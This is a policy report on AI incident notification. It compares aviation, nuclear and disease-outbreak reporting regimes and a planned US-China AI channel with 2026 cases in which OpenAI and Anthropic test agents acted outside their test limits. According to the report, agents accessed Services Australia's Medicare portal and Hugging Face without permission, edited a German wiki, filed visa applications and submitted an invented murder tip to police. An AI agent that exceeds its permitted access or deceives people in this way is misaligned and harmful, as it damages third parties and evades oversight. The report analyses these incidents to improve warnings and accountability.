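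Licensing matters most for confidential reporting. The FAA can encourage a pilot to report by offering not to suspend the licence the pilot needs to work. An AI engineer has no such licence, and worries more about being fired or sued for revealing company secrets. NASA also accepts reports from people without licences, and a law could protect engineers from dismissal. Such a law might work, but it would offer a different protection from aviation's, so pilots' willingness to report is weak evidence that engineers would.

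Aircraft are easier to trace than AI agents because they carry registration marks and flight recorders, while an agent may use a borrowed account and leave most of its record with the developer. Models also change within months, so a final report that takes a year may describe one that nobody uses any more. But aircraft are arguably easy to identify because governments made rules about it, and governments could also require identifiers for agents and minimum periods for keeping logs. If that is right, AI would need similar rules before anyone could expect aviation's reporting systems to work as well for it.

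Aviation emergencies and near misses are not always obvious, which weakens the objection to comparing them with AI incidents. Nobody sent a distress message about MH370 for five hours after it disappeared, and Annex 13 covers near misses that the country concerned may not know about. Aviation sets a time limit after which silence is a reason to call, and a developer could set a similar limit for an unexplained login in its agent's log. A controller can notice silence because they know to the minute when to expect an aircraft. An organisation that has never dealt with the developer isn't expecting to hear from it, so the deadline has to bind the developer.

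## Contact points between governments, and the US-China AI channel

Governments have tried for decades to make each other report emergencies quickly. Treaties on nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks require most countries to have a contact point that answers at any hour, and some rival powers have hotlines for military crises. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a similar channel for AI incidents.

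### Nuclear accidents

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 01:23 on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not warn other countries. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, and Swedish officials worked out that the contamination came from abroad. Moscow announced the accident that evening, about 68 hours after the explosion.

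Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. A country must "forthwith" notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the countries that may be affected when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the material has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that could matter for another country's safety. Details such as the likely cause and the weather can follow. Like Annex 13 in aviation, the convention sets no deadline in hours.

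Each country names a contact point that sends and receives these notices and must be available around the clock. The IAEA staffs its own desk and runs regular exercises, the simplest of which check whether the national contacts answer. These arrangements address the bounced emails and unstaffed offices that stop most organisations with no prior contact from reaching each other, but they can't make a government send the first message.

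In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance produced in nuclear reactors. The IAEA asked countries in the region whether anything had happened, and none reported an accident. *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium from an undeclared major nuclear release in 2017* (Masson et al., 2019) combined more than 1,300 measurements and traced the release to the southern Urals, most likely to the Mayak reprocessing plant in Russia. Russia denied that Mayak was the source.

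The wording of the reporting trigger may have made it easier for a government to stay silent. Levels elsewhere in Europe were too low to harm anyone's health, so a government could argue that the release had no safety significance abroad and so did not have to be reported. The country that had the accident makes that judgment first, and it has the most to lose from a strict reading.

Other governments at least knew something had happened, because their air filters had collected the ruthenium. A government that kept quiet about an AI agent's break-in would be much harder to catch.

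### Disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations, in force since 2007, require each of 196 countries and territories to have a *National Focal Point*, an office that the World Health Organization (WHO) can reach at all times. The trigger is more practical than the nuclear one. Officials ask four questions about an outbreak:

- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
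- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. It must report a few diseases, such as smallpox, whatever the answers are. The WHO can also act on news reports and other unofficial sources. It can ask a country whether a report is true, and the country has 24 hours to give at least an initial reply.

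In *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences in carrying out their functions*, Packer, Halabi and colleagues (2021) asked the focal points how well this works. Of the 196 they contacted in late 2019, 121 answered at least in part. Most knew how to notify the WHO and thought they had the expertise to do it. Their difficulties were mainly inside their own governments, where other ministries did not cooperate or share information, computer systems were poor, and some focal points lacked the authority to report an event. The 75 that did not reply may well include some of the weakest, so the overall situation is probably worse than these answers suggest.

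A few weeks after the survey closed, on 27 December 2019, a hospital doctor in Wuhan reported unusual pneumonia cases to local health officials. The WHO's office in China learned of the outbreak on 31 December from a statement on the Wuhan health commission's website, not from the focal point. The WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January, later than the regulations allow. The WHO's right to ask for information proved more useful than China's duty to notify, but an outsider can only ask after learning of the event some other way.

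Amendments that took effect for most countries in September 2025 require governments to name a national authority to coordinate how they carry out the regulations. This may help in countries where other ministries ignore the focal point, if the new authority has more influence than the focal point did.

### Hotlines between rivals

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of the Soviet leader's messages. The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963 and opened it that August. The link was a teleprinter, not the red telephone popularly imagined, and operators exchanged test messages every hour to keep it working.

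Leaders first used the Washington-Moscow hotline in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, by mistake, and a US aircraft carrier launched planes towards it. Soviet commanders could have taken these for an attack on Egypt, so President Johnson used the hotline to explain what the planes were doing. Supporters of an AI hotline have this kind of message in mind, though nobody can prove that the Soviets would otherwise have misread the planes. Both sides also wanted to hear from each other that day.

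The lines between Washington and Beijing have a worse record. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* describes four occasions when the lines did not help. Karson and Koh, who wrote the paper, work on US-China relations at the think tank IAPS.

| Year | Event | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | US aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | Calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline go unanswered |
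| 2001 | A US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collide near Hainan island | Calls on the same hotline go unanswered |
| 2022 | The speaker of the US House of Representatives visits Taiwan | China leaves the defence ministries' line dormant and cancels related military talks |
| 2023 | A Chinese balloon crosses the United States | China leaves the defence line dormant |

In 2023 the Pentagon asked for a call between the US and Chinese defence chiefs just after a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Three days later it said Beijing had declined. The request had got through, so better equipment would not have helped. Test calls can't show whether a government will refuse to talk in a real crisis.

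A government may refuse because silence expresses anger, or because its officials can't say anything until their leaders have agreed on a position. These four cases are weak evidence of how often the lines work, since a call that calms a minor incident rarely becomes known. But an AI emergency that either side mistakes for an attack would be much more like these cases than like a routine call.

The defence line is also slow, because setting up a call takes 48 hours' notice, according to Karson and Koh. That is longer than the warning took, from break-in to decision, in the example where the invented developer and port authority shared a standing channel.

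### How the AI channel came about

American and Chinese officials first held high-level talks on the dangers of AI in California in 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Xi Jinping seemed serious about wanting an emergency line. Four people who attended a follow-up meeting in Switzerland in 2024 said the Chinese delegation dismissed runaway AI as an academic worry and turned the conversation to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, said Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The two countries still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

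The Trump administration showed little interest in AI talks with China until the spring of 2026, when the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals. The two countries' leaders discussed an AI dialogue in Beijing in May but did not formalise it, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent proposed what the Associated Press calls a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (*US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says*, 2026). According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), the negotiators kept chip export controls out of the discussion. This was probably wise, given what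 had happened in Switzerland.

Trump and Xi accepted the idea at their Washington summit later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two governments' nearly identical statements side by side. Both governments announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange by or in November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House called them "SI incidents", because Trump prefers the term "super intelligence", while the Chinese text kept "AI". Neither text defines "incident", which is a greater difficulty than the two names for the technology. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear what would be serious enough to report or what a notification would contain.

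The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

### What November produced

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the channel would let either country promptly warn the other about a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from a Russian state outlet, quoted him as expecting the two sides to also compare how they test advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that, a week after the speech, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what should happen after an alert.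 The governments had not announced a separate date for the November exchange either.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the account by Chinese state news agency Xinhua, has one sentence on AI, in which Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention the incident channel.

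The next day Bessent announced a different result, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The public therefore has only the US account of this agreement, which covers how armed forces use AI, not how governments warn each other.

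Whether the promised November exchange took place depends on what the governments meant by it. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took it to mean the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, which did take place. If it meant a working session of experts, neither government appears to have announced one. Officials may have settled the details in private, but publicly the channel was still only a plan. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

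### What it might carry, and who might answer

There is no official definition of an AI incident, but VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes three outside experts on what the channel might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and thinks anything involving nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

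Karson and Koh set a higher threshold for warnings than Triolo does. Their proposal, written after the May summit, requires an incident to endanger human life or property and call for an urgent, large-scale response. An agent that broke into a server and only read some files would trigger a warning under Triolo's test but not under theirs. A high threshold keeps trivial messages off the line, but a low one gives operators practice and lets them send a warning before anyone knows how bad the damage is. Karson and Koh try to get both benefits by adding regular non-emergency exchanges to keep the line in use.

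The proposal would also limit the channel to technical facts and exclude discussion of blame. This would make it easier to answer a call without admitting anything. It could also make it harder to ask the most useful question in a suspected attack, which is whether an intruder is one of the other country's AI agents acting by accident. The rules would need to allow that question even if they ban accusations.

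Karson and Koh suggest that the US State Department lead on the American side, since it already runs a round-the-clock centre for exchanging notices with Moscow about nuclear weapons. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which has agreements with the major American developers and knows whom to call there, would support it. In China, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, the main AI regulator, whose staff have the technical knowledge that diplomats lack.

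Karson and Koh prefer civilian hosts because military contacts are often the first to be disrupted when relations worsen. The events of 2022 support this view. The unanswered calls of 1999 and 2001 do not, because they were made on a line between the two governments, not their armed forces. Civilian hosts may make the channel somewhat more durable, but leaders who want to cut off contact can order any ministry to stop responding.

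The arrangement would also cover only two countries. If an American AI agent broke into the Danish port authority's booking server, nobody would have reason to use the US-China channel.

### The case for the channel

Supporters worry most that one government will mistake an accident for an attack by the other. An American agent that escapes a test and enters a Chinese power company's network could look like an American cyberattack, and the developer's logs may be the only proof that it wasn't. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* describes how this could escalate if automated defences on each side respond to one another faster than people can intervene. A warning or a quick answer would give officials a reason to wait, but only if they believed it, and they know that a government planning an attack could send the same message. Regular contact between technical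 staff would help, as would evidence they can check, such as the agent's account names and login times.

The second argument is that both countries can benefit without much trust because they face the same dangers. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that the mechanism requires only that each side admit it is vulnerable. Bessent thinks Chinese officials have recently come to see their vulnerability. According to The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China*, he said they "didn't realize how powerful their open source models are". He was promoting his own proposal, but Karson and Koh point to independent support for his view, noting that China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

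Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that governments in a crisis mostly use arrangements they already have, and that they should set up emergency lines before they need them. The 1963 hotline fits this argument only partly, because the United States and the Soviet Union set it up after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them.

### Mistrust, and missing information

Relations between the two countries remain poor enough that one might not answer the other's call. In September, US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on a large scale, which China called groundless. The US tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" in the same interview in which he praised the agreement on military AI. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told The Straits Times that the two sides could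 easily set up such a mechanism, but that the real question is whether they would use it well.

Karson and Koh reply that a channel which imposes no obligations gives neither side much to bargain over or withdraw from. The ruthenium case offers some support, because a binding treaty produced no report there. Still, a written duty gives officials who want to send a warning something to show a reluctant superior, which a voluntary channel does not. A reasonable compromise would be to agree on a few events that always require a message, as the health regulations do with smallpox.

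Harjani also notes that private companies have no part in the plan. Chatham House observes that they control most of the information about what AI systems do and how they fail, so a government can easily have a working line to Beijing but no information to share on it. Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin make this their main objection in a Project Syndicate article published in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. They write that no US federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents to the government. China's government has more power over its companies but divides the work among several agencies, some of which lack technical skill. Many of the best experts work at institutes that can't demand a company's internal logs. Chinese developers who publish their models for anyone to download may not know about an incident themselves.

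How much a more reliable line between governments would help depends on which step in passing on a warning is weakest. As an invented example, suppose there is a 50% chance that a company tells its government about an incident, an 80% chance that the government passes the warning on, and a 90% chance that the other side answers. The warning then arrives 36% of the time. A line that always got an answer would raise this only to 40%, while a 90% chance that the company reports would raise it to about 65%. The conclusion changes if bad relations cut the chance of an answer to 30%. Only 12% of warnings then arrive, and perfect reporting by companies would raise that only to 24%.

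Triolo thinks both governments would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on when to tell each other. Karson and Koh accept that weak domestic reporting could cause confusion, but they would start on the channel now, because it costs little and both the reporting rules and the channel take years to set up. Their argument is stronger, as long as the governments can also use the channel to ask questions. A Chinese hospital that finds an intruder already has the evidence its government needs to ask Washington about the intrusion, whether or not any American company has reported anything. Washington would still have to find out which company to call and get an answer from it that night.

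## AI incidents of 2026 in which the warning came late

During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic discovered that AI agents they were testing had acted on other organisations' computers, outside the limits of the tests. The companies then had to tell the owners. By early October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The dates of only a few of these notifications are public. The fullest record concerns Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. In November, at a senator's request, the government released almost 100 pages of its emails and text messages about the case.

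### Services Australia

Information Age used those documents to reconstruct the case almost hour by hour. An OpenAI agent entered the agency's Medicare statistics portal early on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded this by 12 August, and emailed the agency at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September. Agency staff first looked at it the next afternoon.

| Stage | Dates (Australian time) | Length |
|---|---|---|
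| The agent's access to OpenAI's record of it | 19 June to 12 August | At most 54 days |
| OpenAI's record to its email | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| The email's arrival to its first reading | 10 September, 2.42 a.m., to 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | 35.5 hours |
| First reading to closure of the portal | 11 September to 15 September, 6 p.m. | About 4 days |
| Closure of the portal to news reaching the Prime Minister's office | 15 to 19 September | About 4 days |

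The process took 92 days: 54 to detect the event, 29 to notify the agency and nine for the news to reach the top of the government. OpenAI may have found the access some days before 12 August. If so, detection took less time and the company waited longer to notify the agency, but the two stages still total 83 days.

Some reports give other dates for the access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) gives 18 June, which was still the date in California. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, dated it to 18 July. That date is a month late and would shorten the apparent detection time from 54 days to 25.

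#### The 54 days

A telephone line to the Australian government could not have helped OpenAI notice the breaches sooner. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of the company's statement, reports that OpenAI began reviewing its earlier tests after the intrusion at Hugging Face in July. OpenAI learned of its part in that intrusion on 20 July. By then, 31 of the 54 days had passed, and the review took up to 23 more.

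OpenAI may have had a reason to investigate sooner. Its agents had also been writing to a German wiki, where a moderator noticed the traffic in June. According to SiliconANGLE, someone on OpenAI's San Francisco network began browsing the wiki on 21 June, two days after the Medicare access, and the agents stopped editing the next day. OpenAI later said it had historically treated such behaviour mostly as a research question to describe in publications. Under that approach, probably no one was responsible for telling the owner of the affected website.

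#### The 29 days

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to the people affected. He also said staff had thought of the event as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

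A lack of contacts explains little of this delay. OpenAI had a team in Australia. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September, and the breach did not come up, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian summary of Guardian Australia's reporting. Either Altman did not know about the breach yet, in which case the news was moving slowly inside OpenAI, or he knew and passed up a chance to tell the government in person nine days before his staff wrote to an inbox.

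Waiting for the facts is defensible when a mistaken warning would do harm, but to protect itself the agency needed to know only that outsiders could run commands on its server. Its staff closed the portal on 15 September, at least 34 days after OpenAI recorded the access. OpenAI found no sign that its agent had kept a way back in, but anyone else who found the flaw could have used it during those weeks. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned it is "better to inform even with partial information". This is already the principle in Annex 13 for aircraft accidents.

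#### The nine days

OpenAI's email went to an inbox for public security tips, which staff at Services Australia checked in a "daily sweep". A sweep every 24 hours should have found the email within 24 hours, but it waited 35 and a half. Either the staff missed it in Thursday's sweep, they did that sweep before the email arrived at 2.42 a.m., or they didn't do one that day. The agency also had a security operations centre that worked around the clock, but the email didn't go there.

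The wording may have slowed the response further. OpenAI described its message as notice of a "security vulnerability", and explained in the body that its model had already used the flaw to read files on the server. Services Australia handled it much as it might handle a tip from a researcher. Staff began triage on Friday and on Monday started checking whether the flaw was real. On Tuesday they confirmed it with the help of penetration testers, who break into systems with permission to find weaknesses. They told the Australian Signals Directorate at 5.26 p.m. and took the portal offline at 6 p.m.

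They also rated the incident "low" in impact. That was reasonable, since the portal held statistics and OpenAI had reported no access to patients' records. Marles later called it the first known case of an AI agent entering Australian government systems without permission. A scale that measures lost data does not account for that, which may be why the agency planned to brief its minister's office at a regular catch-up meeting two days later.

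Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nothing until 19 September. That afternoon an adviser to the minister asked the agency's security chief whether he had involved the institute. He had not, because his staff had focused on confirming the problem, fixing it and searching for other signs of the intruder. The adviser suggested telling the institute early the following week, because people would ask when it had been told.

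Understanding the event took the longest. OpenAI had offered a briefing in its first email. The Signals Directorate contacted the company's Australian team on 16 September and helped to arrange a call with the security team in San Francisco the next day. Both sides were willing to talk, but the call did not take place until 22 September, five days after it was arranged and 12 days after the email. The government services minister, Katy Gallagher, said officials were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until they had that briefing.

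#### What a standing contact would have cut

If the two organisations had already agreed on a line with a duty officer at each end, OpenAI could have used it at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September instead of sending the email. If the agency had then closed the portal by 6 p.m. that day, the closure would have come five days earlier, shortening the 88 days between the access and the closure by just under 6%.

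If OpenAI had instead called within two days of its record of 12 August, it would have saved at least 27 more days. A number to ring might have encouraged an earlier call, but most of this saving depended on OpenAI deciding to call, which it could have done using the contacts it already had. Only better monitoring could have removed the remaining eight weeks of the delay.

A standing contact could also have shortened the nine days it took to inform the Prime Minister's office, if the agreement had listed who else in government to tell. Earlier notice would have mattered for public trust and for the other Australian bodies involved, but it would not have closed the portal sooner, because the agency had closed it four days before the office knew.

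Around the end of September, OpenAI told the New South Wales government within 48 hours about another intrusion. Kwon credited alarms that now sound during a test when an agent uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. By then OpenAI had also decided to notify people before it fully understood an event, and had been in contact with Australian officials for weeks. Because these three changes came close together, it is unclear how much each one helped speed up the warning.

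#### Complaint and apology

Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, after a call with Altman. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that the way it had notified the government was unacceptable. His complaint about the delay is hard to rebut. OpenAI can partly defend its choice of address, which Services Australia had set up for outsiders to report security problems, and which a researcher would have been right to use. But OpenAI was reporting what its own agent had done inside a government server, and could easily have telephoned as well. The agency was checking its security inbox only once a day.

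OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and Kwon opened his evidence to the inquiry with another apology. He agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not written, so the late warning was probably the only one Services Australia would have received.

### Hugging Face

By contrast, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, found the intruder itself but did not know whose it was.

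| Date in July | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 to 13 | OpenAI's agents are active in Hugging Face's systems until Hugging Face contains them |
| 16 | Hugging Face makes the intrusion public and says it does not know which AI model was behind it |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion has affected its own data |
| 19 | An alert inside OpenAI leads its staff to investigate a test |
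| 20 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about stolen credentials, and the two companies find that they are investigating the same incident |
| 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

The discovery on 20 July was partly luck. OpenAI's staff had found credentials for Hugging Face accounts among files the agents had collected, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation, and an outside account that OpenAI was examining too. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) also reports that OpenAI did not see the connection until this exchange.

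#### The earlier message

OpenAI messaged Hugging Face on 16 or 17 July to ask about the effects of the attack, not to give a warning. It wrote as a possible victim and did not yet know that it was responsible. Some accounts date the message to 16 July, the day of Hugging Face's disclosure, including *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which takes its dates from a recorded talk by OpenAI staff. OpenAI's later technical report gives 17 July, and Willison's timeline most likely combined the two days.

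This also helps explain an apparent contradiction. Paganini (2026), in *Reuters*, relays the news agency's report that the two companies did not speak to each other about the intrusion until about 20 July. The report's sources could easily have been unaware of a customer's query, which different people may have handled. OpenAI told Reuters that the report contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them.

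OpenAI was already a Hugging Face customer, and it reached the company a day after the disclosure and again on the day it found the credentials. Finding an address and getting through were therefore not the obstacles. For at least three days, the two companies could reach each other and each held half of the evidence, but neither compared its half with the other's.

#### A query to every developer

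A direct line helps only if the caller knows whom to call. On 13 July, Hugging Face could not tell whether its intruder ran on a large developer's model or one that anyone can download, so a dedicated line to OpenAI would have been one of many it might have tried. Asking all the main developers at once whether the agent was theirs would not have required a guess.

Such a query would probably have worked sooner with the right details. The name of an OpenAI server may mean nothing to an outsider, but OpenAI's staff could have recognised it in minutes. If Hugging Face had found the name by 13 July and received an answer the next day, the two companies would have made the link six days earlier. A query sent alongside the public disclosure on 16 July, and answered within a day, would have gained three days. Hugging Face had already contained the intrusion, so OpenAI would have benefited most.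 It could have stopped tests that it kept running until 19 or 20 July, and begun warning the owners of other accounts that its agents had used.

A vaguer query might well have produced a wrong answer. OpenAI's monitoring had raised an alert about the agents on 27 June, and the staff on duty advised that the test could continue. After a second alert on 5 July, the company made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, but the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' actions. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company's admission that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. If Hugging Face had asked on 14 July whether OpenAI had lost control of an agent, an honest employee could have said no. Malaysia Airlines also gave controllers false reassurance in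 good faith on the night MH370 disappeared.

Asking every developer also creates work. If 200 organisations a month each asked 20 developers about an intruder, each developer would have to run 200 searches a month, nearly all fruitless. Each query would also spread details of an unfinished investigation to 20 companies, any of which might leak them. A coordinator could reduce both problems by checking the queries first and comparing their technical details with those it had already seen, though this would take time. If the intruder had used a downloadable model on private machines, no developer could have recognised it.

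Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by 16 July. Investigators could have sent the query themselves if they had known which developers to ask, but the link came from OpenAI's call about the credentials.

#### Models that would not read the logs

Hugging Face also had to work out what the intruder had done, using a log of more than 17,000 events. It first gave the material to leading AI models hosted by other companies. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the providers' safety filters blocked these requests because they contained real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face's staff then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on their own machines.

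This was a problem of first contact. The providers had no arrangement for recognising Hugging Face as a defender, so their automatic filters treated its security team like any stranger with an attack script. OpenAI runs a programme that gives vetted defenders fuller access to its models, and it added Hugging Face after the incident. Organisations can complete this vetting in advance, much as they can exchange telephone numbers.

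The refusals don't seem to have delayed Hugging Face much, since it says it finished an analysis in hours that would usually take days. Most organisations would find it much harder to switch to a model they run themselves. Hugging Face specialises in AI models and had the computers to run a large one, which a port authority or a town council would not. It advises other defenders to choose and test a model of their own before an emergency. They could then use it even if no provider answers, and without sending stolen passwords to an outside company.

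The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* asks whether OpenAI would have recognised the attack if Hugging Face had not moved its analysis to its own machines. Hugging Face didn't name the providers whose models had refused to help with the analysis. If OpenAI was among them, traces of its own agents' work had reached its filters days before its staff made the connection.

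### Visa applications and a false tip

On 8 October, Anthropic told the US State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*, all were incomplete and the department processed none. The next day Anthropic briefed the White House, which replied that developers must report such incidents.

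Reports disagree about when the model filed most of the applications. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* dates 19 to August and one to May, without giving a year. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) puts the 19 in August 2025 and the single one in May 2026, while HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* puts them all in 2026. The State Department heard about the 19 applications five to ten weeks after they were filed if the filing was in August 2026, or more than 13 months after if it was in August 2025. The department's account lists August before May, which fits 2025 slightly better.

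On 18 July, another Anthropic model filled in a form on a police website with an invented tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. Anthropic discovered this 72 days later, on 28 September, and the police heard about it on 7 October, nine days after that. The company had been reviewing its test records since July, but started with the cybersecurity tests, where it expected the most serious incidents, and only later widened the search to include milder incidents.

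Neither recipient was likely to notice the problem on its own. A handful of unfinished forms looks like the work of careless applicants, and the police website's spam filter had caught the tip before any detective saw it. The filter also kept the delay from doing harm. If the tip had got through, detectives could have spent 81 days looking for a person who did not exist, and only Anthropic's records would have shown that the tip was false.

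Anthropic took nine days to inform the police, less than a third of the time OpenAI took to inform Services Australia. Anthropic had the advantage of finding the tip four days after Albanese had publicly criticised OpenAI for its delay. The table compares the cases.

| Affected organisation | From the agent's action to the developer's discovery | From discovery to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia | At most 54 days | At least 29 days |
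| Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day |
| Philadelphia police | 72 days | 9 days |
| State Department, 19 applications | Three to nine weeks, or about 13 months | One to three weeks |

In the three cases with firm dates, the developer probably took longer to discover what its agents had done than it then took to tell anyone. This would not be true of Services Australia if OpenAI had found the access much earlier than its record of 12 August.

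### Accounts from the parties involved

Much of this account relies on what the companies chose to publish. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. This was true of the alert on 19 July, but the company did not describe until August how Hugging Face's reply had revealed the connection. OpenAI also asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the incident, but limited their review to events between 7 and 13 July. The review therefore covers the agents' behaviour but not the week in which the two companies failed to recognise each other's incident.

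The German wiki case shows how much accounts of these incidents can leave out. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI confirmed the case only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. Anthropic left the organisations' names out of its October report and said that some of them had asked it to.

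The Australian documents are better evidence, because officials wrote them at the time and did not expect to publish them. But they show the delay inside the government in far more detail than the delay inside OpenAI. For the 29 days before the email, the public has Kwon's explanation but no internal messages to check it against.

These are also only a few cases out of more than 100 notices from OpenAI alone, and they became public because they involved governments or a well-known company. A notice that reached the right person within hours would rarely make the news. The detection times are biased too, because OpenAI and Anthropic found the Australian and American government cases by searching old records, which could only turn up old incidents. The 54 and 72 days therefore show how long incidents went unnoticed before the companies began to look, and the 48 hours in New South Wales may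 be closer to what the companies can do now.

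## Rules and agreements for reporting AI incidents

OpenAI emailed Services Australia although no law required it to. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they currently decide for themselves whether to report what their agents have done, and that they would welcome a law on such reporting, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

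Several governments have laws on reporting AI incidents, but under those now in force, reports go to a public authority. Instructions to warn the affected organisation appear mostly in voluntary guidance, drafts, plans and company promises. The table shows the situation in early December 2026.

| Arrangement | Status | Who tells whom | Deadline | Is the affected organisation told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
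| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to meet duties in force | Developers tell the EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, by severity | Not required |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Developers tell the state | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Not required |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to start in January 2027 | Large developers tell the state | 72 hours | Not required |
| China's generative AI measures | In force | Providers tell regulators | Promptly | Not required |
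| White House statement | No stated mechanism or penalty | Developers tell the federal government | Immediately | Developers must cooperate with those harmed |
| US key practices | Voluntary guidance | Developers tell affected parties and federal agencies | Any legal deadline that applies | Yes |
| Australia's planned law | Bill due in 2027 | AI companies tell affected parties | Undecided | Yes, if the bill follows the plan |
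| Frontier Model Forum | Running since 2025 | Members tell each other | None | Only if it is a member |
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Launched in 2024 | Anyone tells MITRE, which passes anonymised data to members | None | Not its purpose |
| Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) | Draft | Members tell affected organisations and the exchange | At once, then four business days | Yes |
| OpenAI's disclosure framework | Company promise | OpenAI tells the public | 6 or 12 business days, none for complex cases | Possibly, in complex cases |
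| OpenAI's reply to Singapore | Company promise | OpenAI tells affected organisations | Immediately, once it is confident | Yes |

### What the laws require

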